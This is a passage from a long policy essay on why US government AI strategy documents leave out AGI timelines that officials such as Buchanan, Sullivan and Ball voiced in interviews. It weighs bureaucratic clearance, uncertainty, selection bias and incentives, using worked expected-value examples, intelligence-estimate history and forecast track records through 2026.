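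On this view, classified annexes should also be bolder than the public texts. CSIS reported that, months before the memorandum came out, Maher Bitar of the National Security Council staff said it would be "speaking to many audiences at once" and that part of it would stay classified. CSIS also named NSC-68, a Cold War strategy from 1950, as one of the memorandum's direct inspirations. NSC-68, which was top secret until 1975, gave year-by-year estimates of the Soviet atomic stockpile and treated 1954 as a critical date. So American officials have put dated forecasts into a secret strategy before, but they had intelligence estimates to base them on. It isn't clear that anyone had an equivalent for AGI in 2024.

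Officials may classify a discussion for reasons other than how bold it is. Ball told Statecraft that they sometimes do it to "keep people out of the room", because classification sharply limits how many people can be involved.

One classified exercise does support the theory. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that in 2022 Sullivan had agencies meet in the White House Situation Room to work through the possible outcomes of an AI race with China, including the arrival of AGI. The details and results are still classified. So the Biden White House was discussing AGI privately two years before it issued a memorandum that doesn't mention AGI. But the exercise also covered trade wars and real wars, and planners include many events in such exercises that they think improbable.

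Third, the theory predicts that different administrations will be similarly silent about AGI, because the agencies, the lawyers and the fear of blame remain when a president leaves. Biden's and Trump's main AI texts are similarly silent, despite the administrations' opposite politics and Ball's unusual procedure. But this would also be true if both administrations had been equally unsure about AGI.

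The term AGI can also survive drafting. The European Commission's plan of April 2025 and the US defence act of that December both mention AGI, though neither gives a year for its arrival. Many lawyers and committee staff must have read the act's section on AGI before Congress voted.

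## The view that documents and officials express the same uncertainty

An official who tells an interviewer that AGI may arrive within a few years is forecasting, while a government that orders tests of AI models or restricts chip exports is planning. People can agree on a plan without agreeing on a forecast. If this difference explains most of the apparent gap, Biden's memorandum and Trump's Action Plan could lack dates for AGI without anyone having removed them. The people who worked on them would have been unsure when AGI would arrive and chosen measures that did not depend on the timing.

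Sullivan argued for planning without forecasting. He assumed for planning purposes that powerful AI would arrive early, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody knew enough in 2025 to dictate detailed rules. He wanted the government to develop standards and other tools that Congress or the president could use if needed, and to decide later when to use them. He also thought that work on immediate problems, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, would build the "muscles" for handling stranger ones.

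Buchanan, who was more confident that very capable systems were close, told The Ezra Klein Show that it was also consistent to conclude from the trend that the technology was coming soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 and 2028. He said a government needs some understanding of what it is doing and why before it acts, but he made an exception for controls on chip exports, which he called "robustly good" and worth imposing early to buy time. The administration asked for public comments on models that anyone can download, and concluded in about July 2024 that it did not yet have evidence to justify restricting them but should keep watching. That conclusion is compatible with expecting AGI in either 2027 or 2050.

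If Sullivan and Buchanan are right, a reader can't infer from a strategy that gives no date for AGI that the officials behind it had no timeline. But planning under uncertainty still needs probabilities, as Sullivan's later work shows. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) wrote that Washington "does not need another prediction about the AI age". They described eight possible worlds, based on two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will progress towards superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on adoption.

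Sullivan and Feldman want officials to pick the most likely world as a base case and test every major policy against it. Officials would look for policies that work in several worlds or that they could reverse, while the intelligence agencies watched for signs of change and updated the odds. The government would also keep a plan ready for each of the eight worlds. This is much more than Buchanan thought anyone could offer in March 2025. The approach also requires many forecasts, expressed as odds that officials keep revising.

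Uncertainty explains why a strategy would not include the sentence "AGI is likely by 2029", but not why it would omit a range, such as a 15 to 60 percent chance. A range is more useful to a planner who is unsure than to one who is certain. The clearance process better explains why the range is missing.

### A cheap measure and an expensive one

In an invented example, two officials in the same ministry disagree about the chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2029. Carr puts it at 15 percent and Dunne at 60 percent. They are considering a $10 billion measure that would save $100 billion if AGI arrives by then and nothing otherwise.

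If the probability is p, the expected saving is 100p, so the measure is worth its cost of 10 whenever p is above 10 percent. Carr, who puts p at 15 percent, expects a net gain of 15 − 10 = 5, and Dunne, who puts it at 60 percent, expects 60 − 10 = 50. Both vote for the measure, and both can sign a strategy that contains the line "The ministry will prepare for the possibility of highly capable AI."

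Now suppose the measure costs 50 and still saves 100. It pays only if p is above 50 percent. Carr expects to lose 35 and votes against it, while Dunne expects to gain 10 and votes for it.

Outsiders who learn that the ministry bought the cheap measure can infer that its officials probably put the chance of AGI by 2029 above 10 percent. They can't tell whether Carr or Dunne is more typical, even by studying the wording of the ministry's documents. If the ministry buys the expensive measure, they can infer that people who think like Dunne won the argument. A government's costly commitments are therefore better evidence of what its officials believe than the wording of its documents.

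Spending is an imperfect guide to the probability an official assigns to AGI, because it also depends on the stakes. If Carr gave AGI a 15 percent chance but thought the expensive measure would save 400, the expected saving would be 60, and Carr would support it. Many measures also have benefits that don't depend on AGI. If the ministry needs new data centres anyway and will recover 45 of the 50 whatever happens, it risks only 5, and the measure is worth funding at any probability above 5 percent.

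A government that doesn't buy something expensive may lack the money or the votes, so not buying is weaker evidence of what it believes than buying. Buchanan told Klein that a robust response to job losses would have required Congress, and that this was "not in the cards".

### "Serious possibility" in 1951

Officials whose views differed as much as Carr's and Dunne's once agreed on a sentence in a real American intelligence estimate. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes the case. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the government's most authoritative intelligence assessments. In March 1951 the board produced one on whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. About twenty specialists worked on the draft, and a committee chaired by the director of central intelligence approved the final text. Its key judgment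 was that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80, the highest was 80 to 20, and the rest were spread between them.

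No attack came in 1951, which counts more against the members who put the chance at 80 percent than against those who put it at 20, but proves neither group wrong. In the invented ministry, all of them would have supported the measure that costs 10, but they would have split over the one that costs 50. The sentence hid what they thought without anyone having to weaken it.

This supports the idea that vague documents can have a more innocent cause than clearance, but it also complicates the claim that documents and officials express the same uncertainty. A group may write "serious possibility" because every member is unsure, or because some members are fairly confident that an event will happen and others are fairly confident that it won't. Ball's White House colleagues sound more like the second kind of group, since he says some expected huge change and others expected AI to peter out.

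Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a chart. "Almost certain" would mean about 93 percent, "probable" about 75 and "probably not" about 30. They reserved "possible", with no adjective in front of it, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and hoped it would prompt readers to plan for contingencies. When analysts could not make estimates about a whole subject, they issued "intelligence assumptions for planning" instead. They once printed a warning in red across a set of tables, in case somebody separated the numbers from the caveats. American officials have known for at least sixty years how to label a planning assumption so that readers don't mistake it for a forecast.

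Kent disliked "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility" because they let writers hint at odds without taking responsibility for them. Sullivan called the early arrival of powerful AI "a distinct possibility". The memorandum's statement that AI "may continue" to become more powerful fits Kent's rules better, because he accepted "may" as a plain synonym for "possible". Sullivan was talking on a podcast, though, and Kent accepted that people speak more loosely than they write.

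In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion article to Kent's, Wark reported a survey that found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Buchanan's "quite likely" therefore probably gave listeners a better idea of the odds he had in mind than Sullivan's phrase did. The CIA later wrote in an introduction to Kent's essay that his efforts to put numbers on such judgments "did not prevail", though American analytic standards now assign probability ranges to words such as "likely".

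### Klein's objection

Klein was unsatisfied with the argument that officials can see AGI coming without knowing what to do. He told Buchanan that people in AI policy would say that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, but that when he asked what to do about it, "things get a little hazy". He wanted at least some "ideas on the shelf" in case the disruption to jobs was severe, and he asked whether the White House had held meetings or written up options.

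Buchanan told The Ezra Klein Show that officials had consulted economists in 2023 and 2024, but that without Congress the work was more "an intellectual exercise" than a policy one. Klein answered that policies begin as intellectual exercises.

Klein was right about that. A paper setting out options costs little compared with most policies. If it costs 1 and might save 100, it is worth writing whenever the chance of that saving is above 1 percent, and both Carr and Dunne would ask for it. Uncertainty about timing can explain why the Biden administration did not propose an expensive programme for displaced workers, but not why Buchanan had so little to describe when Klein asked about the options. Unpublished papers may exist, but Buchanan didn't mention any. He said he shared Klein's dissatisfaction with the usual answers, such as retraining.

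A better defence for Buchanan is that not knowing what to do about AGI is different from not knowing when it will arrive. Someone could be 90 percent sure of AGI by 2029 and still have no good idea what to do about jobs. Understanding AI made this point in the headline of its response to the interview, "Nobody knows what to do about AGI". A strategy that contains little about AGI may therefore reflect a shortage of remedies and give readers almost no information about timelines.

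Buchanan did have a proposal by the end of 2025. In Foreign Affairs, he and Tantum Collins called for a "grand bargain" between technology companies and the government, and argued that American dominance in AI would otherwise erode. He may have needed time away from the White House to work it out. If so, Klein had a point about how little thinking officials had done while they were there.

### Ball's higher standard for public policy

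In *How I Approach AI Policy*, a September 2025 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball guessed that between 2029 and 2035 developers would first build systems that could act on their own over long periods and learn from experience as people do. He would not be very surprised if they came much sooner, and not at all surprised if they came much later. He was willing to let this guess influence his personal decisions, but he wanted "meaningfully higher confidence" before recommending policies that could affect millions of people and impose real costs.

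He told 80,000 Hours that he would bet on his view of the future in financial markets, but he considered even 60 or 70 percent confidence too little for policy, partly because laws are hard to undo. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of frontier models, which would have written into law a threshold based on the computing power used in training. He thought the threshold had gone out of date before the governor vetoed the bill.

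Ball also worried about regulating a technology before anyone knew what form it would take. Developers might get AI to keep learning after its release by giving it an enormous working memory, or by letting it change its own internal settings. He thought the first approach would need rules much like today's, and the second would need very different ones.

Ball's argument implies a further cost in the invented ministry, because acting too early could lock in mistakes. Suppose those mistakes would be worth 20. The measure's cost then rises from 50 to 70, and it is worth taking only if the chance of AGI by 2029 is above 70 percent. Dunne, who puts the chance at 60 percent, votes against it. An official who thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2029 could therefore reject every costly measure on offer, and outsiders would be wrong to infer that the official thinks AGI is unlikely by then.

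Hyperdimensional similarly says that Ball conceived the Action Plan as a set of actions that would be useful whatever the timeline of transformative AI. Some critics called it a "no regrets" document that avoided hard choices, and he replied that "no regrets" was exactly the right posture. He may well be right, but if a measure makes sense on every timeline, including it in the Plan can't show which timeline its drafters believed.

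Ball's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised two objections. The first was that a government that waits until it can see a risk clearly may not have time to respond, whereas it could test and correct rules it adopted a little early. The second was that some doctors recommend one thing to patients but would choose another for themselves, and patients may prefer to hear what the doctor really thinks. Ball answered that he did not trust his own intuitions enough to impose them, and that other people should trust theirs less too.

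That is a good reason to be slow with bans and mandates, but waiting is also risky. If AGI arrives early and does harm, millions of people will suffer the consequences of the decision to wait, and they will have had no more say in it than they would have had in a premature law.

Ball doesn't always favour waiting. Wiblin's summary of the interview lists exceptions such as biosecurity, transparency requirements and encryption that can withstand quantum computers. On encryption, Ball said experts understand both the threat and the solution, so governments can act without knowing when a powerful enough quantum computer will exist. He also tied his position on California's SB 1047 to a capability instead of a date, promising in 2024 to reconsider if models learned to reflect on their work and catch their own mistakes. When OpenAI's o1 did this, he changed his assessment of the risk, and a year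 later he supported the bill's successor, SB 53.

By February 2026 he took rapid progress more seriously still and saw superintelligence within a few years as a real possibility. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he considered what would happen as AI automated AI research. At the cautious end, noticeably better models would come out every month or two. At the other end, companies would reach something like superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years of serious automation. He called the uncertainty itself "the most salient fact" for policymakers. His recommendations changed fairly little. He still opposed detailed safety standards, because he doubted officials could design good ones, but he now wanted independent private bodies to check whether AI companies followed their own safety policies.

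A high bar for regulation suits AI companies, and Ball has since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile from a campaign group. But he made these arguments before he took the job, and he had already supported SB 53.

### Measures that take years

Planning without a date fails when a measure takes a long time to carry out. Ball's approach of waiting for a capability works only if the capability appears well before the danger does. A new state law that comes a year after o1 may be soon enough, but power stations, chip factories and military equipment take much longer to build.

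Suppose a safeguard takes four years to build and is useless unless it is ready when AGI arrives. Officials who expect AGI at the end of 2029 have to start by the end of 2025, while those who expect it at the end of 2035 can wait until 2031, when the safeguard may be cheaper and they will know more about what it has to do. The budget office can't decide whether to release the money in 2025 based only on an instruction to prepare for every possibility. Somebody has to choose a date, or at least a probability that AGI will arrive by a date, and outsiders may be able to work out that choice from the construction schedule even if nobody writes it down.

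The American armed forces make many decisions of this kind. Ball told 80,000 Hours that connecting all their equipment through a common operating system could take 15 to 20 years or more, and that some nuclear submarines are not due to retire until the 2050s. Officials who order parts for those submarines can't wait until the uncertainty about AGI is resolved. If they order the same parts they would have ordered without considering AGI, they are assuming either that it won't arrive in the next few decades or that it won't much change what a submarine needs.

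Even the measures that Buchanan and Sullivan considered sound under uncertainty depend partly on when AGI arrives. Nathan Labenz pointed out on The Cognitive Revolution that chip controls should limit China for the next few years, but that China might build its own chip industry if AGI had not arrived by 2030. Sullivan and Feldman later accepted that the controls would be "essentially useless" if copying breakthroughs was easy because China had developed a viable alternative to American computing technology. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 would therefore consider the controls more useful than someone who expects it in 2040, though both might support them.

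Labenz also asked about plans for very large data centres in the Gulf. Someone who expected superintelligence by 2028 might not want one in Saudi Arabia, where an AI could begin to improve itself outside American control. Sullivan answered without giving a date. He wanted the most advanced training to happen in the United States in any case, and he supported selling chips to Gulf countries, up to a limit, if they met security standards. But officials would have to set that limit, and one that made sense if AGI was two years away could be much too strict if it was twenty years away.

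## The view that the spoken statements are the less reliable evidence

The documents may give a fair picture of what governments expected, and the interviews may make officials sound more certain of early AGI than they were in office. Both earlier explanations instead assume that the spoken statements are reliable and give reasons why the documents are vaguer.

Spoken statements can be unreliable even if nobody is lying. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to talk about it than people who don't. Former officials keep learning after they leave and may misremember what they used to think. Much of what they heard about AI's future came from companies that benefit when governments expect AGI. A bold forecast can also help someone get a job, defend their record or criticise a successor. Agency lawyers don't review a former official's podcast interview before its release. All of these incentives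 and errors would push interviews towards shorter timelines.

### Which officials speak up

Suppose 20 officials worked on a government's AI policy and 5 of them expect AGI soon. After leaving, 60 percent of those 5 talk about it publicly because they are worried. Only 10 percent of the other 15 do, because people who think AGI is probably a long way off have little reason to contact a journalist. On average, 5 × 0.6 = 3 of the officials who expect AGI soon speak publicly, and 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 of the others do. Those who expect AGI soon therefore make up two thirds of the officials the public hears from, although they are only a quarter of the group.

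Journalists can widen the gap. If they interview every believer who comes forward but only half of the others, the public hears from believers and others in a ratio of 4 to 1, and the believers' share rises to 80 percent.

A listener who knew how likely believers and others were to speak could calculate the share of believers in the whole group. In the example, before journalists made their selection, believers were six times as likely to speak as the others. If believers outnumbered the others two to one among those who spoke, they were therefore outnumbered three to one in the group. Nobody knows the real rates for the Biden or Trump White House.

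Buchanan got his interview in roughly this way, by contacting Klein. On The Ezra Klein Show, Klein said that many people from the Biden administration had called to talk about "all the great work they did", whereas Buchanan seemed to want to warn people. Understanding AI described him as trying to convince journalists, policymakers and anyone else who would listen. The colleagues who called about their achievements may have shared his expectations without mentioning them, but Buchanan got an hour on a popular podcast to talk about AGI.

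None of this makes his forecast worse evidence of what he himself thought, but it is poor evidence of what his colleagues thought.

Public statements can also underrepresent officials who expect AGI soon, because those officials may be less likely to speak. The Trump advisers who spoke most about AGI in 2025 dismissed the idea that it was close, although Ball says a good number of his colleagues expected AI to be hugely transformative. If officials were evenly split on whether AGI was close, but only 10 percent of believers spoke publicly, compared with 60 percent of sceptics, the public would hear from six sceptics for every believer.

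### Changed minds and unreliable memories

Klein's introduction contains some of the best evidence for distrusting the interviews. He said the people contacting him from AI companies and government had long thought transformational AI might take five, ten or fifteen years, but by early 2025 expected it in two or three. If that was true of the officials among them, some of the change may have come after they finished work on the memorandum. A drafter who expected AGI in ten years would have had no reason to write about 2027. Klein didn't say which of these people were officials or when each of them changed their mind.

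People also tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. Before Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their answers. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A former official who in 2024 gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance might, after a year of rapid progress, sincerely remember saying 40 percent.

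This doubt applies to Buchanan's recollection that the trend lines had looked very clear from the White House, and to his remark that officials knew AI's effects on jobs would not be "a question we were going to confront in the president's term". He made that remark when Klein was pressing him about how little the White House had prepared for those effects. It is convenient for him to remember it this way, but it could still be true.

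Even the wording of an interview can be uncertain. In a machine transcript of The Ezra Klein Show, Buchanan says the administration was building a foundation for something that "is coming". The forum post *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* quotes an edited transcript in which he says "was coming". If he said "is", he was giving his opinion in March 2025, but if he said "was", he may have been recalling what the White House already believed.

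Hindsight explains Sullivan's statements much less well, because he said similar things before and after leaving office.

### What the companies told the White House

Buchanan explained to Klein why officials depended on AI companies. He said AI was basically the first revolutionary technology that the Defense Department had not funded. The department had helped fund nuclear weapons, GPS and the early internet, which gave the government an understanding of those technologies that it lacked with AI. To find out what next year's models would be able to do, officials had to rely heavily on the firms building them. The government's AI Safety Institute began testing frontier models only near the end of Biden's term.

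Those same firms were telling Buchanan that the technology was coming sooner than he thought. He said the closest they came to a specific request was asking for a lot of electricity in the United States. In his last days in office, Biden signed an order to speed up construction of data centres and their power supply. Buchanan said the White House had seen for itself in late 2023 and 2024 that energy would become a bottleneck, so the order doesn't show that the companies' forecasts were a sales pitch. But a firm that needs power stations will get more help from a government whose officials think AGI is close.

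The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, turned this suspicion into a general argument in 2025. It said that the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for ever larger models, which favours the few companies with enough computing power and data to build them. It also said that AGI becomes "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can justify almost any present harm or expense by claiming that AGI will solve everything later. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that AGI had the best chance of solving climate change. On this account, warnings that AGI could be catastrophic also help the companies, because they portray the technology as immensely powerful.

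AI Now also pointed to the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s to produce general advances in AI. Hopes for new military abilities and fear of Japanese competition had made the programme attractive. According to the institute, it failed even by its own standards, so American officials have been too optimistic about AI before.

The companies' interest, like that of von der Leyen's sources, is a good reason to check their forecasts but a weak reason to reject them. AI Now also exaggerates what it criticises. It says AI firms constantly assert that AGI is "months or weeks away", but the claims it cites include one of "as little as two years" and another, from the head of Google DeepMind, of five to ten years. Nor do all technology companies benefit from belief in AGI. Klein pointed out that AI developers wanted the chip export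 controls, while chip makers such as Nvidia did not. If belief in AGI helped to justify those controls, it cost Nvidia sales in China.

Buchanan denied that companies had written the administration's policy. He said the requirement to share safety test results surprised them, and not all of them were thrilled. That is a fair answer about regulation, but companies can shape officials' expectations without asking for any rule. He also said he could see the trends himself while working in a job with no corporate interest. Public tests did show models improving quickly, though companies ran many of those tests. Most likely, officials had real evidence that AI was improving and relied on the companies to judge how far and how fast it would go next.

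### Later jobs and political aims

AI companies hire former officials, sometimes very soon after they leave government. *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit* (Carter, November 2026) reported that Driscoll would fill a new position on using AI for national security. Officials who expect such jobs may avoid calling the companies' forecasts hype. But Driscoll's experience would have qualified him for that work whatever he thought about AGI.

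For the people whose forecasts have attracted most attention, the order of events matters.

| Speaker | Date | Statement | Work at the time | Job at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan | March 2025 | Extraordinarily capable AI "quite likely" by January 2029 | Out of government | None then |
| Sullivan | Summer 2025 | Early powerful AI "a distinct possibility" | Harvard | None then |
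| Ball | August 2025 | Enormously useful machines between 2027 and 2030 | Leaving the White House for a think tank | Announced ten months later |
| Krishnan | 2025 | Imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" | White House | None then |
| Chhabra | September 2025 | "Transformative capabilities" within three years | Anthropic | Began before the statement |
| Ball | June 2026 | The Action Plan was partly for later, more convinced readers | Leaving the think tank for OpenAI | Announced in the same episode |

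Only Chhabra was working for an AI developer when he gave his forecast. Buchanan had no such job and was at least as bold, so a salary can't be the general explanation. The prospect of a job is harder to rule out, since people can adjust what they say long before they get an offer.

Ball returned to the Foundation for American Innovation when he left government in August 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. His timeline shortened while he was at the foundation, before he announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. He told Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) that many of the key breakthroughs "on the path to transformative AI" had come from the company. Someone who believes that has an obvious reason to work there. A link between bold forecasts and jobs at AI companies could therefore arise because people take the jobs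 based on what they already believe.

His new job is another reason to be wary of his claim that he wrote the Action Plan partly for later, more convinced readers, because he announced the job in the same episode in which he made the claim.

Political aims, like a job, can give people a reason to say AGI is near. Buchanan wanted the Trump administration to "tighten the screws" on China's supply of chips and to help AI companies protect their models from theft. Both measures seem more urgent if AGI is two years away than if it is twenty. He may have wanted them because he expected AGI soon, but a former official who wanted them for other reasons would also have had reason to stress the early dates.

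Sceptical officials have interests too. Krishnan had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that the Revolving Door Project calls a major backer of the AI build-out. The firm's investments gain from excitement about AI but could lose if fear of AGI leads to strict rules for start-ups. The view that AI is very valuable but AGI isn't close suits such an investor. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and he had a deregulatory policy to defend. Even after Mythos had alarmed others in the administration, he treated the alarm as politics. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks suggested the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had prompted new calls for AI reform, was "orchestrated".

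Readers who discount Chhabra's forecast because of his ties to Anthropic have similar reasons to discount Krishnan's and Sacks's. Those reasons apply less to Sullivan's uncertainty and Buchanan's forecast, though Buchanan still had a record to defend.

### The dispute over Ball's role

People can also exaggerate their role in a document when they are interviewed. In the summer of 2026, three White House officials told the *New York Post* that Ball had overstated his part in the Action Plan, according to SmarterX, an AI education company. They called him a junior-to-mid-level analyst whose ideas were regularly ignored, and one said he was "at best a nuisance, and at worst irrelevant". Ball dismissed the report with jokes.

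The officials spoke anonymously and during a feud. Ball had predicted that the administration would eventually create regulatory risk for firms that used Chinese AI models. Sacks asked whether he was promoting regulatory capture, which would help his new employer, and Ball said he had not meant to endorse the policy. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* reported that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, then called him the AI world's "supreme village idiot". In June Ball had also written that nobody he knew in the administration had any experience of frontier AI. Hayes, in *Do you know Ball?*, also quotes officials complaining to the *Post* about "his idiotic commentary".

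Other descriptions give him more credit. Statecraft introduced him in 2025 as the plan's "organizing author", and MeriTalk wrote that August, well before the feud, that he had played a large role in developing it. The Revolving Door Project, which is hostile to him, calls him its primary author and credits him with two of the executive orders that Trump signed with it. But these descriptions may all come from Ball's own account, in which case they don't confirm it. In March 2026 he described his role more modestly, saying in The Ringer's *American Democracy As We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* that his main task had been "to play a role in the drafting".

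Ball and the officials could both be partly right, because governments often assign drafting to people without much authority over policy. Ball probably wrote much of the plan. The claim that his superiors regularly ignored his ideas is harder to reconcile with his statement that nothing he cared deeply about and pushed for was left out.

The disagreement matters because Ball is the main witness to how the plan went through clearance. If he was less important than he says, people above him could have decided to avoid AGI without telling him. His testimony would still be good evidence about the text he handled, but weaker evidence about why the White House approved it in that form.

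### Kennedy in public and in private

Historians can partly test the view that officials' public words are a poor guide to their beliefs when they have records of both public and private statements. In *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs* (2009), the political scientist Jonathan Renshon compared John F. Kennedy's public and private statements using operational code analysis, which classifies the verbs that leaders use about themselves and others. For example, a leader who mostly says that other countries threaten and punish is scored as seeing a more hostile world than one who says that they promise and support. Other scores measure how much control the leader thinks he has over events and whether he prefers cooperation or conflict.

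Kennedy's public and private scores were broadly similar. Renshon concluded that public statements could be a useful guide to a leader's private beliefs, even though speeches have an audience and speechwriters often draft them.

The result counts against dismissing everything officials say in public, but it doesn't show that their AGI timelines are reliable. Renshon studied one president, and the method measures a leader's general outlook, not the leader's estimate of how likely something is to happen by a certain year. A leader can describe the world in much the same way in public and in private while overstating a particular danger. In his 1960 campaign, Kennedy wrongly said that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in missiles, and historians still disagree about how far he believed it.

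Kennedy was also in office when he made the statements that Renshon compared. The study therefore supports relying on Sullivan's speech at the National Defense University more than relying on what Buchanan said after he left office. A closer test would compare what former officials said on podcasts with the emails they wrote in the White House, but most of those emails are not yet available.

### How the forecasts of 2025 have fared

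Whether an official believes a forecast is a separate question from whether it is correct. Buchanan could have taken his forecast from company executives, misremembered how long he had held it, and still have been correct. If it does turn out to be correct, that won't show that he believed it in 2024. An official who first expected early AGI in February 2025 and one who had expected it since 2021 would be equally accurate if they made the same forecast in March.

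By December 2026 predictions of rapid progress had held up well. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, when Buchanan spoke to Klein. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace lasted another year, 27 hours would become about 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

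Most of these are software tasks, and completing half of them is a low standard for replacing a worker. METR also isn't entirely separate from the people in this dispute. The Revolving Door Project says that Ball advises METR and that METR works with OpenAI and Anthropic. But other tests support the same conclusion. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

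On The Ezra Klein Show, Klein said that people at firms that do a lot of coding expected AI to write most code by the end of 2025 or 2026. Infobae reported that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The forecast has come true at leading AI companies, though their figures don't show how much code AI writes elsewhere.

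Buchanan's "extraordinarily capable" systems have therefore arrived, more than two years before the end of Trump's term. Whether they count as "AGI" depends on the definition. He also doubted that AI would be able to do almost any human cognitive task within about four years, which may prove too cautious. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Everyone who wrote the update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. These forecasts are based mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company. Only a few months earlier, the group had expected these systems to arrive later.

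The sceptics' record is mixed. Krishnan was right if "imminent" meant 2025, but his remark looks premature if it meant 2027 or 2028. As Krishnan was leaving the White House, the *Washington Post* reported that advances in AI had led some in the administration to reconsider the approach he had promoted (Zakrzewski, 2026). Sacks was right that several companies would stay close together. In November 2026 Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, found Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models roughly level. But his description of models that need heavy prompting and constant checking is out of date, since agents now often finish a day's software work alone.

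Critics outside government made more careful claims, and some of these are still unsettled. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, agreed with Klein that AGI would matter a lot when it came but thought he was too certain that it was close. Klein's estimate of two to three years runs until March 2028. The AI Now Institute cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their judgement was about a method, not a date, and companies have since added much besides scale, including models that reason at length and agents that work in teams, so early AGI would not by itself prove those researchers wrong.

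AI has spread through the economy more slowly than its abilities have improved. Only about a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. AI has not yet taken over most office work, as someone might have expected it to after hearing the 2025 interviews, although Buchanan had told Klein that the effects would be uneven and would reach some firms well before others.

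## Whether beliefs about timelines changed policy

An official can sincerely expect AGI within a few years and still make the same decisions as a colleague who doesn't. If that happened in Washington, the argument over what the documents left out matters less than it seems, because policy would have been much the same whatever officials believed about timelines.

A decision is strong evidence of a belief only if people without the belief would probably have decided differently. Suppose an outsider puts the chance that an official expects AGI soon at 50 percent, then learns that the official backed a measure. If 90 percent of officials who expect AGI soon would have backed it, and 80 percent of those who don't, the chance rises only to 53 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.7). If those figures are 60 and 10 percent, it rises to 86 percent (0.6 ÷ 0.7).

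The main American decisions differ a lot in how well they separate the two groups.

| Decision | Someone expecting AGI soon would probably | A doubter would probably | Another motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on selling AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, October 2022 | Cut China off fast and accept the cost | Restrict less, or only the machines | Slowing China's military and its chip industry |
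| AI Safety Institute, from late 2023 | Want power to stop a release | Accept a small voluntary body | Cyber and biological risks of existing models |
| No plan for displaced workers, 2023 to January 2025 | Draw up options early | Wait | No votes in Congress |
| Order on data centres and power, January 2025 | Build in America as fast as possible | Support it as ordinary industrial policy | Electricity shortages and clean energy |
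| Rule on worldwide chip exports, January 2025 | Limit computing power abroad at once | Sell widely before China can compete | Smuggling through other countries |
| Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, summer 2025 | Refuse | Allow | A trade truce and a share of the revenue |
| Order on frontier models, 2 June 2026 | Make early government access compulsory | Deal with hacking only, or do nothing | Protecting banks and government networks |
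| Forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models, 12 June 2026 | Restrict all comparable models for a long time | Act on a specific danger, or not at all | The government's quarrel with Anthropic |

### The chip controls of October 2022

The controls the Biden administration announced on 7 October 2022 stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* explained. They also restricted the machines that make advanced chips.

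The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) gives a detailed history of the export controls, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Before joining the administration, Buchanan, Chhabra and Saif Khan had co-written reports at a Georgetown University think tank that called for tighter limits on selling chips and chipmaking machines to China. A commission set up by Congress recommended export controls in 2021. Biden's team had instructions before the inauguration to start work on controls for the machines, and then extended the plan to AI chips. Biden approved the plan by early 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so the excitement that followed can't have caused the controls.

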